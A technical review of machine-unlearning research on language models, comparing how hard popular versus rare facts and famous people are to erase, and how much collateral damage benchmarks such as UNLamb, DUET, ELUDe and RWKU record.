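Borisiuk and colleagues built a benchmark called UNLamb from 11,600 facts ranked by page views. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on all the facts, then erased the most or least popular 5%, 10% or 15%. For both steps they used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves its original weights unchanged. In the main comparison, they applied four unlearning methods to both popular and unpopular facts, with two passes over the facts to be erased and the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

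Whether popular facts were harder to erase from the 8-billion-parameter model depended on the method. After fine-tuning, the model's recall score was 1.000 on the most popular tenth of the facts and 0.969 on the rarest tenth. Popular facts were easier to erase with gradient ascent, which reduced the popular score to 0.191 and the rare score to 0.633, and with NPO, which reduced them to 0.411 and 0.763. They were harder to erase with gradient difference, which left the scores at 0.998 and 0.852, and with RMU, which left them at 0.882 and 0.726.

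Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are markedly harder to remove. On Llama, their evidence is mostly the damage that removal does to the retained facts. When gradient ascent erased the popular facts, recall of the retained facts fell from 0.989 to 0.409, compared with 0.867 when it erased the rare ones. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.670 to 0.659.

In Gemma 7B, by contrast, recall of popular facts started at 0.91 and was still between 0.85 and 0.89 after gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO. Recall of other facts about the same subjects was 0.47 before and 0.47 to 0.49 after. The same methods reduced recall of rare facts from 0.46 to between 0.25 and 0.32. The popular facts were therefore harder to erase, but the lack of damage to other facts isn't surprising when the training changed so little.

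RMU lowered Gemma's recall of popular facts to 0.74, but recall of other facts about the same subjects fell more, from 0.47 to 0.20. A learning rate that severely damaged Llama's knowledge under gradient ascent was too low to erase popular facts from Gemma, so the same settings do not affect every model equally strongly.

### Damage per unit of forgetting

A simple way to account for uneven forgetting is to divide the damage by the amount forgotten:

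$$\text{price} = \frac{R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}}{F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{after}}}$$

$R$ is recall on the retained facts and $F$ is recall on the facts to be erased. A ratio of 0.5 means the model lost half a point of $R$ for every point of $F$ it lost. The following table gives this ratio for the UNLamb results on Llama 3.1 8B. It leaves out gradient ascent on 15% of the facts, which reduced every score to zero.

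| Share erased | Method | Popular: forgotten | Popular: retention lost | Popular: price | Rare: forgotten | Rare: retention lost | Rare: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gradient ascent | 0.809 | 0.580 | 0.72 | 0.336 | 0.122 | 0.36 |
| 10% | Gradient difference | 0.002 | −0.001 | – | 0.117 | 0.011 | 0.09 |
| 10% | NPO | 0.589 | 0.158 | 0.27 | 0.206 | 0.053 | 0.26 |
| 10% | RMU | 0.118 | 0.393 | 3.33 | 0.243 | 0.367 | 1.51 |
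| 15% | Gradient difference | 0.816 | 0.444 | 0.54 | 0.519 | 0.262 | 0.50 |
| 15% | NPO | 0.987 | 0.851 | 0.86 | 0.926 | 0.803 | 0.87 |
| 15% | RMU | 0.181 | 0.680 | 3.76 | 0.232 | 0.636 | 2.74 |

At equal strength, erasing a tenth of the facts with NPO did three times as much damage when the facts were popular. But it also erased nearly three times as much of them, so the damage relative to the amount erased was almost identical. With 15% of the facts, this ratio was again about the same for popular and less popular facts under both gradient difference and NPO. It was clearly higher for popular facts under gradient ascent at 10% and under RMU. The RMU results are weak evidence, however, because RMU did more damage than erasure in every case.

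Changing the learning rate can completely change the result. At a third of the usual rate, gradient ascent on 15% of the facts halved recall of the popular ones, to 0.499, but left recall of the rare ones at 0.941. A researcher who tried only that setting would have concluded that popular facts are easier to erase than rare ones. At two thirds of the usual rate, recall of both groups fell to around 0.02, and the model also lost the facts it was meant to keep. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar reversal when they compared two unlearning methods in models that handle images and text. RMU outperformed the other method when both used one learning rate, but did much worse when both used another.

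Even the price is only a rough substitute for comparing models at equal forgetting, because damage may grow faster than forgetting does. Chew and colleagues define retention cost as the loss of other knowledge needed to push the target below a chosen score. For pretrained knowledge, and under several assumptions about the model, they prove a lower bound:

$$\text{cost} \ge \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

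Here $\gamma$ is the required drop in the target's score, and $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. As $\gamma$ grows, the squared term dominates. If actual damage were proportional to the square of forgetting, forgetting twice as much would do four times the damage, so the damage per unit of forgetting would double even if popularity made no difference.

This could account for the gradient-ascent result at 10%. The method erased 2.4 times as much of the popular set as of the rare set, so under the square rule, damage per unit of forgetting would be 2.4 times as high for the popular set. It was only twice as high. A lower bound doesn't prove that damage follows a square, but it is a reason to distrust any difference in damage per unit of forgetting when the amounts forgotten are very different.

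Popular and rare subjects also differed in which other facts were damaged. For every point forgotten, NPO removed 0.39 points of recall on other facts about the popular subjects, compared with 0.15 for the rare subjects. For facts that only shared an answer with the forget set, the loss was larger for rare facts (0.34) than for popular ones (0.26). Gradient ascent showed the same reversal. Losing a subject's other facts does no harm when the aim is to remove the whole subject.

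### City facts before and after fine-tuning

UNLamb fine-tuned every model before unlearning. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether that step matters. Their benchmark, DUET, has 28,600 facts and scores each fact's popularity by adding up the Wikipedia links recorded for its subject and its answer. They kept only facts for which the released Llama-3.1-8B already gave an answer close to the correct one. They then ran the same unlearning methods on the released model and on a copy they had fine-tuned on all the facts.

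In their main experiment, Borisiuk and colleagues erased either the 482 most popular or the 482 rarest facts about cities, then measured the damage to 500 other city facts. The figures below, calculated from the changes in ROUGE-L they report, compare forgetting with damage to the other facts. A negative number under "forgotten" means the model scored higher on the facts it was meant to forget.

| Starting model | Method | Popular: forgotten | Popular: retention lost | Popular: price | Rare: forgotten | Rare: retention lost | Rare: price |
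|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Gradient ascent | 0.729 | 0.256 | 0.35 | 0.637 | 0.058 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned | Gradient difference | 0.715 | 0.229 | 0.32 | 0.231 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuned | NPO | 0.572 | 0.141 | 0.25 | 0.559 | 0.046 | 0.08 |
| Released | Gradient ascent | −0.152 | 0.007 | – | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.71 |
| Released | Gradient difference | −0.142 | −0.013 | – | 0.227 | 0.092 | 0.41 |
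| Released | NPO | −0.156 | −0.017 | – | 0.242 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

In the fine-tuned model, erasing popular facts did at least three times as much damage as erasing rare ones under every method. With NPO, the model forgot almost the same amount in both cases, so differences in forgetting can't explain why erasing popular facts did three times the damage.

That match is less exact when another language model judges the answers. By its scores, NPO erased 0.586 of the popular facts and only 0.252 of the rare ones, so the square rule could explain the whole difference in damage per unit of erasure. The rule could not explain the difference under gradient ascent, where the judged ratios were 0.51 for popular facts and 0.08 for rare ones. The extra damage therefore looks real for city facts in a fine-tuned Llama model.

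The released model does not fit this pattern. When the researchers tried to erase popular facts from it, its ROUGE-L score rose from 0.766 to 0.918 under gradient ascent, and rose similarly under the other two methods. Because the model did not forget the facts, these results cannot meaningfully show how much damage forgetting them would do. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning signal acts as more training on familiar facts.

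Unlearning probably changed how the model phrased its answers as well as how many it got right. The judge accepted 91.5% of the released model's answers about popular facts before unlearning and 80.4% after gradient ascent, so accuracy fell even though the answers shared more wording with the reference. Since 91.5% is well above the shared-wording score of 0.766, many of the original answers must have been correct but worded differently from the reference.

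By the judge's scores, popular facts in the released model were harder to erase, losing 0.10 to 0.12, about half of the 0.22 to 0.24 that rare facts lost. But erasing them did not consistently do more damage. Under gradient ascent, the judged damage figure was 0.78 for both groups. The figure for popular facts was twice that for rare facts under gradient difference and a third of it under NPO.

Borisiuk and colleagues also measured where the correct answer's token ranked among the model's predictions, but this measure shouldn't carry much weight because it can move in the wrong direction. After gradient ascent on the released model, the average rank worsened from 34 to 42 for popular facts and from 9 to 230 for rare ones, which would otherwise be strong support for the idea that popular facts resist erasure. In the fine-tuned model, however, the rank of the rare answers improved from 111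 to 50 even as the model lost most of its ability to give them.

The Gemma results are hard to reconcile with either pattern. In the released Gemma 7B, gradient ascent lowered scores on popular facts from 0.698 to 0.032 and on rare facts only from 0.515 to 0.267, so popular facts were easier to erase. Before unlearning, the judge had accepted just 21% of Gemma's answers about rare facts, so there was little rare knowledge to remove. After fine-tuning, gradient difference and NPO left scores on popular facts almost unchanged at about 0.96, while scores on rare facts dropped to around 0.3. Gradient ascent erased the popular facts completely and lowered recall of the retained facts from 0.923 to 0.315.

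### Why cities may be a special case

Erasing popular facts no longer did more damage to retained facts when the researchers used a mix of subjects instead of cities. In the fine-tuned Llama model, popular facts ended with scores between 0.46 and 0.48 and rare ones between 0.65 and 0.67, while the retained facts ended at about 0.74 in both cases. The popular facts therefore seem to have been erased more fully for the same damage, unless they had started much lower. In the released model, retained facts ended between 0.61 and 0.69 after unlearning of popular facts and between 0.49 and 0.59 after unlearning of rare ones. Borisiuk and colleagues take this test as confirmation that popularity matters in other domains too. The test does show a difference between the groups, but not the extra damage from popular facts that appeared with cities.

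Cities may be unusual because of how DUET scores popularity. One of its popular questions asks which country Cayenne is in. Cayenne is a modest city in French Guiana, and the fact ranks as popular largely because its answer is France. If many popular city facts have large countries as answers, unlearning them repeatedly trains the model against those countries' names. That would also harm the model's recall of other city facts with the same answers, including some in the retain set. The damage would then depend more on how many answers the facts share than on how famous the cities are.

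Similar wording could add to the effect, because it can spread damage between unrelated facts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning a single simple fact in Llama-3.2-1B disrupted unrelated facts, and that more distant facts were disrupted less, at around 8%. In the main DUET experiment, the erased and retained facts were all about cities, so they were similar in form whether or not they were similar in meaning.

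### Does unlearning only undo the fine-tuning?

Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model in UNLamb had a recall score of 0.051 on the rarest 15% of facts and 0.536 on the most popular 15%. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.973 and 0.999. It therefore accounted for about 95% of the model's final recall of the rare facts and a little under half of its recall of the popular ones. An experiment that appears to compare rare facts with popular ones may instead be comparing recently learned facts with ones the model already knew.

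Recently learned knowledge seems easier to erase. Chew and colleagues paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught two image-and-text models the invented items by fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, the models' knowledge of the invented items fell sharply within the first pass over the data, while their knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. In *PULSE* (2025), another study of image-and-text models, unlearning fine-tuned knowledge reduced the models' general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning pretrained knowledge reduced it by over 90%.

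One theoretical reason for this is that a developer who has kept the original weights can remove fine-tuned knowledge by restoring them, without losing anything the model knew before. For a celebrity the model learned about during pretraining, there is no earlier copy that lacks only that knowledge.

This confound would make popular facts look more resistant, since more of what the model knows about them comes from pretraining. It can't explain why they faded faster than rare ones in Llama under gradient ascent and NPO, but it may help explain the damage. Gradient ascent on a tenth of the facts left popular recall at 0.191, far below the model's 0.536 on a similar set before fine-tuning, so it must have destroyed knowledge from pretraining. Rare recall fell to 0.633, which means unlearning could have left intact the little that the model knew about those facts before fine-tuning.

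DUET is less exposed to this problem because the released model already scored 0.691 on the rare city facts. Gradient ascent lowered the fine-tuned copy's score to 0.350, so it removed more than fine-tuning had added. When the targets were popular, recall of retained facts fell to 0.733, below the released model's 0.871, so that damage also went beyond undoing the fine-tuning. Retained recall stayed above the released model's level, at 0.931, when the targets were rare.

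Borisiuk and colleagues repeated the city experiment on a model in which they had fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. Popular facts were again easier to erase than rare ones, the reverse of what the resistance hypothesis predicts. Gradient ascent at the usual learning rate took the popular facts from 0.998 to 0.439 and left the rare ones at 0.991. At twice the rate, gradient difference reduced popular facts to 0.044 and rare ones only to 0.942. None of these studies explains this second effect of fine-tuning.

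One possible reason is that popular facts in the forget set share more answers and links with each other, so each update helps erase several of them. Shah and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why gradient ascent on a whole topic erased its best-connected facts most thoroughly. Whatever the reason, a model that was just trained on both popular and obscure facts is a poor test of whether years of publicity make someone hard to erase.

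### Larger models

Borisiuk and colleagues report that the difference between popular and rare facts grows with model size and is clearly visible only at 8 billion parameters. However, the smaller models in UNLamb had barely learned the material, so unlearning could reduce their recall much less. After the same fine-tuning, recall of the rarest tenth of facts was 0.160 at 1 billion parameters, 0.211 at 3 billion and 0.969 at 8 billion. Recall of the retained facts was 0.129, 0.341 and 0.989, respectively.

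At 3 billion parameters, gradient ascent did 0.35 units of damage per unit of forgetting for popular facts and 1.30 for rare ones, the opposite of the result at 8 billion. The figure for rare facts is unstable because the model forgot so few of them, but it certainly doesn't show a weaker version of the same effect. The UNLamb results can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of how well it learned the facts.

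Krishnan and colleagues' synthetic experiment is better suited to the question, because their models completed almost all the biographies correctly before unlearning. Unlearning stopped the models from answering questions about the targets, but it left more of the biographies intact in larger models. The repeated people remained harder to erase at every size. This suggests that removal becomes harder in larger models, whoever the target is, and that question-and-answer tests increasingly overstate how well it worked. Their largest model had only about a fortieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, so the trend may not continue.

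### Resistance has better support than extra damage

Well-known facts are harder to erase when a model learned them in pretraining, with the released Gemma model as the main exception. Krishnan and colleagues found this with invented biographies that differed only in how often they were repeated, and with real facts in OLMo. The judged scores for the released Llama model show the same pattern. It does not hold in general for models that have just been fine-tuned on the facts.

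The evidence does not support a general rule that erasing well-known facts does more damage. The clearest evidence for such a rule comes from tests on city facts in a fine-tuned Llama model. The same researchers found no such effect with mixed subjects, and inconsistent results without fine-tuning.

Erasing popular facts can still do damage, because removing them as thoroughly as rare ones takes harsher unlearning. Borisiuk and colleagues found that popular facts often needed more aggressive settings, and they propose adjusting the learning rate to a fact's popularity.

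None of these experiments erased a famous person. The real facts tested in OLMo were largely about capitals and books, most of the DUET results concern cities, and the people in the synthetic biographies were invented, with six attributes each. The forget sets also mixed single facts about many subjects, whereas entity-level unlearning has to erase everything about one subject.

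## What happened when whole celebrities and franchises were erased from language models?

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes an early attempt to erase an entire franchise from a language model. The two Microsoft researchers tried to make Llama-2-7B, a chat model, forget the Harry Potter books. Their attempt took about one GPU-hour, while Meta had used more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train the model.

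### Replacing Hogwarts with a generic school

Eldan and Russinovich decided against gradient ascent for two reasons. Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" after "Hello, my name is" would mostly damage its ability to use the phrase "my name is", and a model that learned not to name Ron as Harry's best friend would name Hermione instead. They wanted to replace each word in the text with one that a model with no knowledge of the books might plausibly have predicted.

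To identify words specific to the Harry Potter franchise, the researchers further trained a copy of the model on about 3.1 million tokens of text from the books and synthetic discussions of them. The copy became so focused on Harry Potter that it completed "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing in the prompt mentioned the books. If the copy gave a word a higher score than the original model did, the word probably belonged to the franchise.

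They also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and phrases with generic replacements. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch became "Skyball". The researchers put the replacements into the text and recorded which words the original model then predicted. They combined the two sets of scores for each possible next token:

$$s_{\text{generic}} = s_{\text{swapped}} - \alpha \max(0,\; s_{\text{copy}} - s_{\text{swapped}})$$

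Here $s_{\text{swapped}}$ is the original model's score after the replacements, $s_{\text{copy}}$ is the copy's score on the unchanged text, and $\alpha$ was 5. If the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "the" at 8, and the copy scores them at 11 and 8, the generic score for "Ron" drops to 5 while "the" stays at 8, so "the" becomes the new target word.

Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the unchanged books for about 150 steps, with the generic words as the correct continuations. The text still mentioned Hermione and Ron, but the model learned to continue it as if it came from some other story. Shah and colleagues' generic-text method works similarly.

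When asked who Harry Potter was, the new model described a British actor, writer and director. It named a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends. To measure the change, Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and scored how much the completions showed knowledge of the books. Details unique to the books counted five times as much as typical wizarding themes. This familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

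After unlearning, the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and still knew the wizarding insult "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich suspected that this knowledge came from text outside their forget set, which did not cover subjects such as the theme park and merchandise. Any franchise this famous also appears in text that a forget set can miss.

They also thought the books might have been easier to erase because they contain many invented names. A similar dictionary for a real politician would have to replace the names of countries, parties and colleagues that the model still needs to know.

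### Other researchers test the same model

Eldan and Russinovich released the model and invited others to look for leftover knowledge. Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested it in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) and found that its familiarity score was 77% lower than the original model's. Eldan and Russinovich's own figures work out to a drop of about 98%. Both teams used GPT-4 as a grader, but Eldan and Russinovich had found it inaccurate enough that they checked their final results by hand.

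The model was also less familiar with the books when prompted in Spanish or Russian. But its familiarity score rose when Lynch and colleagues added either a short summary, the opening lines of the first book, or a jailbreak to the prompt. After they fine-tuned it on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, it was almost as familiar with them as the original Llama-2. Some of that gain could be new learning, since a tenth of the books contains a lot of information.

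On Harry Potter trivia, however, the altered model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and only slightly worse when choosing between two answers. Lynch and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers to easy questions from each model's internal states, and these worked equally well on both. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights.

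Lynch and colleagues argue that the familiarity score is unusually favorable to this unlearning method, because a model scores high by writing Harry Potter terms, which the training discouraged. The training had much less effect on how well the model answered questions. Krishnan and colleagues found the reverse with invented people. Their models stopped answering questions but could still complete biographies.

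The altered model also did worse on related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. This loss had barely shown in its scores on general benchmarks. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that their method might erase more than the books, but assumed that further training on related text could easily repair the damage.

This one attempt therefore left most of the target knowledge in place and still harmed the model's performance on related subjects. The evidence for that harm is weaker, because Lynch and colleagues measured it with the familiarity score they had just criticised. The model may have retained all its knowledge of English mythology and only become less likely to write about it in specific terms.

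### Erasing people from Wikipedia's most viewed pages

Choi and colleagues built a dataset called ELUDe to test removing everything a model knows about one famous subject. For each of the 20 targets, they identified people whose pages and the target's page linked to each other, then chose the ten with the most page views over the previous three years as neighbours. The targets shared many neighbours, so there were 144 different ones instead of 200.

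The researchers used GPT-4o to turn the Wikipedia pages into 15,651 question-answer pairs about the targets and 90,954 about the neighbours. When they checked the pairs for one target, they judged that about 14% of the forget set was not about that target. One question, for example, was about the occupation of Cristiano Ronaldo's mother. A forget set like this trains the model to forget facts about relatives and colleagues as well as the celebrity.

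Their own method, Opt-Out, combines NPO and training on retained material with a penalty for changing the weights:

$$L = L_{\text{NPO}} + L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\, SW(\theta, \theta_0)$$

$SW$ approximates the Wasserstein distance between the current weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Choi and colleagues expected the penalty to allow large changes where they are needed for forgetting and discourage changes elsewhere.

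The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five targets that they erased one at a time. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.5 | 51.2 | 68.1 |
| NPO alone | 89.7 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| NPO with retain training | 82.6 | 46.6 | 62.5 |
| Opt-Out | 87.8 | 46.6 | 63.2 |
| Instruction to refuse | 64.8 | 51.3 | 67.2 |

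NPO by itself has the best forgetting score because it broke the model. The model's answers contained none of the correct words, whether the question was about the target or a neighbour. Retain training prevented this collapse. Opt-Out's extra penalty improved forgetting by 5.2 points without changing retention, although an average over five people is weak evidence for ranking two similar methods.

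Opt-Out's retention score of 46.6 was only 4.6 points below the original model's. Its answers about neighbours were as good as before, containing 62.0% of the correct words compared with 61.4% originally. Most of the loss came from general instructions, where that share fell from 47.7% to 35.9%, and from MMLU, where accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

The model probably retained its knowledge of the neighbours because the researchers trained it on other questions about the same 144 people. When they left neighbours out of the training, it retained much less. A provider can therefore protect neighbours it lists in advance, but ELUDe does not show what happens to people missing from that list.

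### How an instruction compares with unlearning

The last row shows the effect of instructing the model to say it did not know the answer to questions about the target, and to answer all others as well as it could. This only suppresses the knowledge, since the weights don't change. Retention did not fall, and the MMLU score dropped by less than one point.

The forgetting score of 64.8 is hard to interpret because it combines three different measurements:

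$$FQ = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{1-P} + \dfrac{1}{1-R} + \dfrac{1}{T}}$$

$P$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and $R$ is the share of that answer's words that the model produces. $T$ is the truth ratio, which compares the probability of several wrong answers with that of a reworded correct answer. Their harmonic mean, a kind of average, is low if any of the three is low.

With the instruction, the share of correct words fell from 63.7% to 13.5%, not far from Opt-Out's 6.3%. The probability of the correct answer fell only from 40.7% to 26.5%, while Opt-Out lowered it to 2.2%. The truth ratio barely moved, from 46.4% to 47.4%, but Opt-Out raised it to 75.4%.

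The instruction gained 19.3 points even though it removed nothing, so the score overstates removal. It also understates the instruction's effect on what users see, because two of the score's three parts depend on probabilities that do not appear in an answer. The instruction worked almost as well as Opt-Out against someone who can only ask a hosted chatbot ordinary questions.

An instruction also works only if the model follows it. The smaller Phi-3.5-Mini still produced 57.2% of the correct words with the instruction, compared with 64.6% without it. In Lynch and colleagues' tests, telling the original Llama-2 to act as if it did not know Harry Potter lowered its familiarity score less than Eldan and Russinovich's training did.

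Refusal training changes answers more reliably than an instruction does, but it can also make the erased material detectable. Choi and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish erased question-answer pairs from reworded versions using only the unlearned model's losses. The classifier was right 48.6% of the time for Opt-Out and 69.1% of the time for refusal training with retained material, compared with 50% for guessing.

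### A benchmark of 200 famous people

Jin and colleagues' benchmark, RWKU, tests forgetting with 13,131 probes about 200 famous people. Some are sentences with a gap for the model to fill, and others are direct questions. More than half of the probes are adversarial. For example, the model may have to play an expert, answer a question in another language or name the person from clues.

Another 11,379 probes test neighbour knowledge, meaning related facts that the model should keep. After Stephen King is erased, for example, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Separate tests cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency.

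RWKU gives the researcher only the target's name and a brief description, with no texts to erase or retain. Jin and colleagues had the model write about each target and used that text as the forget set. They tested Llama-3-8B with 100 people as targets, one at a time. In the table below, a good method has a low forget score and a high neighbour score.

| Method | Forget score | Neighbour score | Neighbour points lost per point forgotten |
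|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 0.31 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 0.34 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 67.4 | 0.50 |
| Instruction alone | 12.8 | 55.7 | 0.52 |

MMLU accuracy started at 65.7% and stayed above 63% with every method in the table. A developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed neighbour losses of 12 to 35 points.

In RWKU, the instruction hid the most about the targets but also did the most harm to answers about neighbours. In ELUDe, it didn't harm those answers. This may be partly because ELUDe asks about other people, while many RWKU neighbour questions concern the target's own works and associates, which a cautious model might refuse to discuss. The wording of the instruction may also matter, since Choi and colleagues told the model to answer everything else as well as it could. Either way, the model still has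 the neighbour knowledge and can use it again once the instruction is removed.

Refusal training taught Llama to refuse direct questions about the targets but left most of the facts in the model. Its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, while its score on filling gaps in sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

The choice of forget set made a large difference to neighbours. When Jin and colleagues used gradient ascent on the targets' Wikipedia pages instead of the model's own text, the forget score was almost the same, at 41.4, but the neighbour score was 68.1 rather than 79.0. They suggest that the Wikipedia pages contained a lot of irrelevant material. This could be a particular problem for famous people, whose long pages describe many other people and events.

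Erasing several people together was harder still. With 30 targets at once, gradient ascent began to break the model.

### Have neighbour losses shrunk?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, also built their forget set from what the model, Llama-2-7B, recalled. They repeatedly asked it about a person, kept the names and events that came up often, and turned the connections between them into questions whose answer was the target's name, such as which artist released "Blank Space". They tested the method on the eight people who appear in both RWKU and ELUDe.

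With NPO, the method reduced the forget score from 67.8 to 33.0, the strongest forgetting in the study. The neighbour score fell from 69.0 to 40.4, a much larger loss per point forgotten than NPO caused in 2024. Performance on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, fell from 40.6 to 16.6, while MMLU lost only about a point.

With gradient ascent, the results hardly changed whether the statements in the forget set were all true, all false or a mixture. Every answer was the target's name, so the training may have worked mainly by making the model less likely to produce that name, whatever the question said about the person.

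In *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared their new unlearning method with an older one at nearly equal levels of forgetting. They used LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words throughout an answer instead of writing from left to right. Their method trains the model to respond to a question about the target as it would if the question were hidden. The table shows their results, averaged over RWKU's probe types, beside those for Llama-2-7B.

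| Model | Method | People | Forget score | Neighbour score | Neighbour points lost per point forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Gradient ascent | 8 | 67.8 → 53.7 | 69.0 → 63.8 | 0.36 |
| Llama-2-7B | NPO | 8 | 67.8 → 33.0 | 69.0 → 40.4 | 0.82 |
| LLaDA-8B | Gradient ascent | 10 | 46.3 → 8.8 | 46.2 → 22.2 | 0.64 |
| LLaDA-8B | Hidden-question method | 10 | 46.3 → 8.9 | 46.2 → 38.3 | 0.21 |

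On LLaDA, when neither used retain training, the new method erased about a third as much neighbour knowledge as gradient ascent for the same amount of forgetting. The new method's answers were often fluent but wrong. For example, one named Bruce Willis as the star of *Enter the Dragon*. Several older methods instead kept repeating the same word fragments.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar improvement on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding its technique to existing methods raised the average retain score on RWKU from 0.52–0.60 to 0.67–0.69. These figures compare unlearning methods with one another and don't measure how much the model lost compared with its original state.

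The remaining losses may be concentrated close to the target. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the retained facts closest to the erased material were harmed most, and they designed their method to train on those facts more often. Su and colleagues, by contrast, found that gradient ascent without retain training harmed other topics nearly as much as the target's own topic. Retain training could explain the difference if it repairs distant knowledge more easily than knowledge close to the target, but no experiment here tests that directly.

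Many recent results do not show what happens to neighbours. In the main comparison in *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), the RWKU scores cover only forgetting and general ability. The paper's method reduced Llama-3-8B's forget score from 80.1 to 27.7 and its general score from 63.5 to 56.5. Gradient ascent reduced them to 8.1 and 24.5. Jin and colleagues had not seen such a near-collapse when they used gradient ascent on single targets.

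Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (*RepSelect*, 2026) controlled for damage by stopping every method once the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text had changed by a fixed small amount. They then tried to restore the erased knowledge with further training. Across RWKU and four other datasets, their method kept the probability of the erased answers down far better than older methods did. But equal damage on Wikipedia text does not guarantee equal damage to knowledge closely related to a celebrity.

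Neighbour losses have therefore shrunk in some direct comparisons between methods, but there is no clear downward trend since 2024. The studies differ in models, numbers of people and amounts of forgetting. Even before unlearning, LLaDA's neighbour score was about half of Llama-3-8B's.

### What a lower forget score can hide

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, tested whether RWKU's forget score reflects how a model behaves. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models to avoid ten famous people, using a different reward for each version. One reward favoured answers without words on a list, and another favoured refusals. A separate language model then judged the trained models' answers to questions not used in training.

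In the 3-billion-parameter model, the word-avoidance reward lowered the forget score by 31.6 points and the neighbour score by 7.3. The refusal reward lowered them by 26.1 and 12.9. Word avoidance worked better by the forget score, but the judge found that the model trained this way still revealed facts about the target in about a third of its answers, while the model trained to refuse revealed none. These figures are medians over the ten people.

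A third reward favoured useful answers about the broader topic that revealed nothing specific to the target. On the new questions, this version was helpful about the broader topic in 98% of its answers and leaked target facts in under 2%. RWKU's forget score did not distinguish this behaviour from refusal or leakage, though the difference would be obvious to anyone using the model.

Other researchers have also lost confidence in RWKU's original ROUGE-L scoring. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports ROUGE-L scores mainly for comparison with earlier work and bases its main RWKU results on a language model's judgement.

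### No obscure people for comparison

Neither ELUDe nor RWKU includes obscure people as targets, so they cannot show whether celebrities are harder to erase. Choi and colleagues chose popular pages because a test of forgetting needs information the model already contains. Jin and colleagues examined some little-viewed Wikipedia pages, but only to confirm that models had memorized famous people better.

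Li, Zhang and colleagues come closest to comparing famous and obscure people, because they also tested TOFU's invented authors. Mapping the information a model held took an average of 88 rounds of questioning for each famous person and 14 for each invented author. However, the invented authors appeared only in a small fine-tuning set, and the researchers used different search settings for the two groups. The difference suggests that there is much more to erase about a celebrity, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to remove the few facts a model has about a real private person.

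## Are private individuals really easier to forget?

Rare encyclopedia facts that a model learned in pretraining are usually easier to remove than common ones. This seems to imply that private people, whom training text hardly mentions, should be easier still to remove. Krishnan and colleagues introduce their study by contrasting unlearning that Montreal is a city in Canada with unlearning the first author's phone number, but none of their experiments tested phone numbers.

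The inference could fail if facts about private people don't behave like rare encyclopedia facts, or if a fact that seems to fade in tests can still be recovered from the weights.

### Obscure people on Wikipedia are not private

Even an obscure person with a Wikipedia page usually has some public role. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) compared popular and obscure technologists, tennis players and actors, but even the obscure ones needed a Wikipedia summary box and at least 15 sentences of text to be included. *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning dataset of "real-world personal data", whose 2,492 people also come from Wikipedia.

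The facts differ as well. An encyclopedia records birthplaces, employers and published works, which connect a person to subjects the model knows from elsewhere, while a postcode or an identity number has few such connections. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that nobody can work out one person's social insurance number from another person's, or from a birthday. If models also store such facts separately, erasing them should do little damage to the model's other knowledge.

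Some private people also appear fairly often in training text. News stories about a film star, for example, may name the star's children many times. According to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*, OpenAI has agreed to test whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' minor relatives who are not themselves public figures. Text about a celebrity could link such a child to the celebrity as closely as it links a colleague or co-star.

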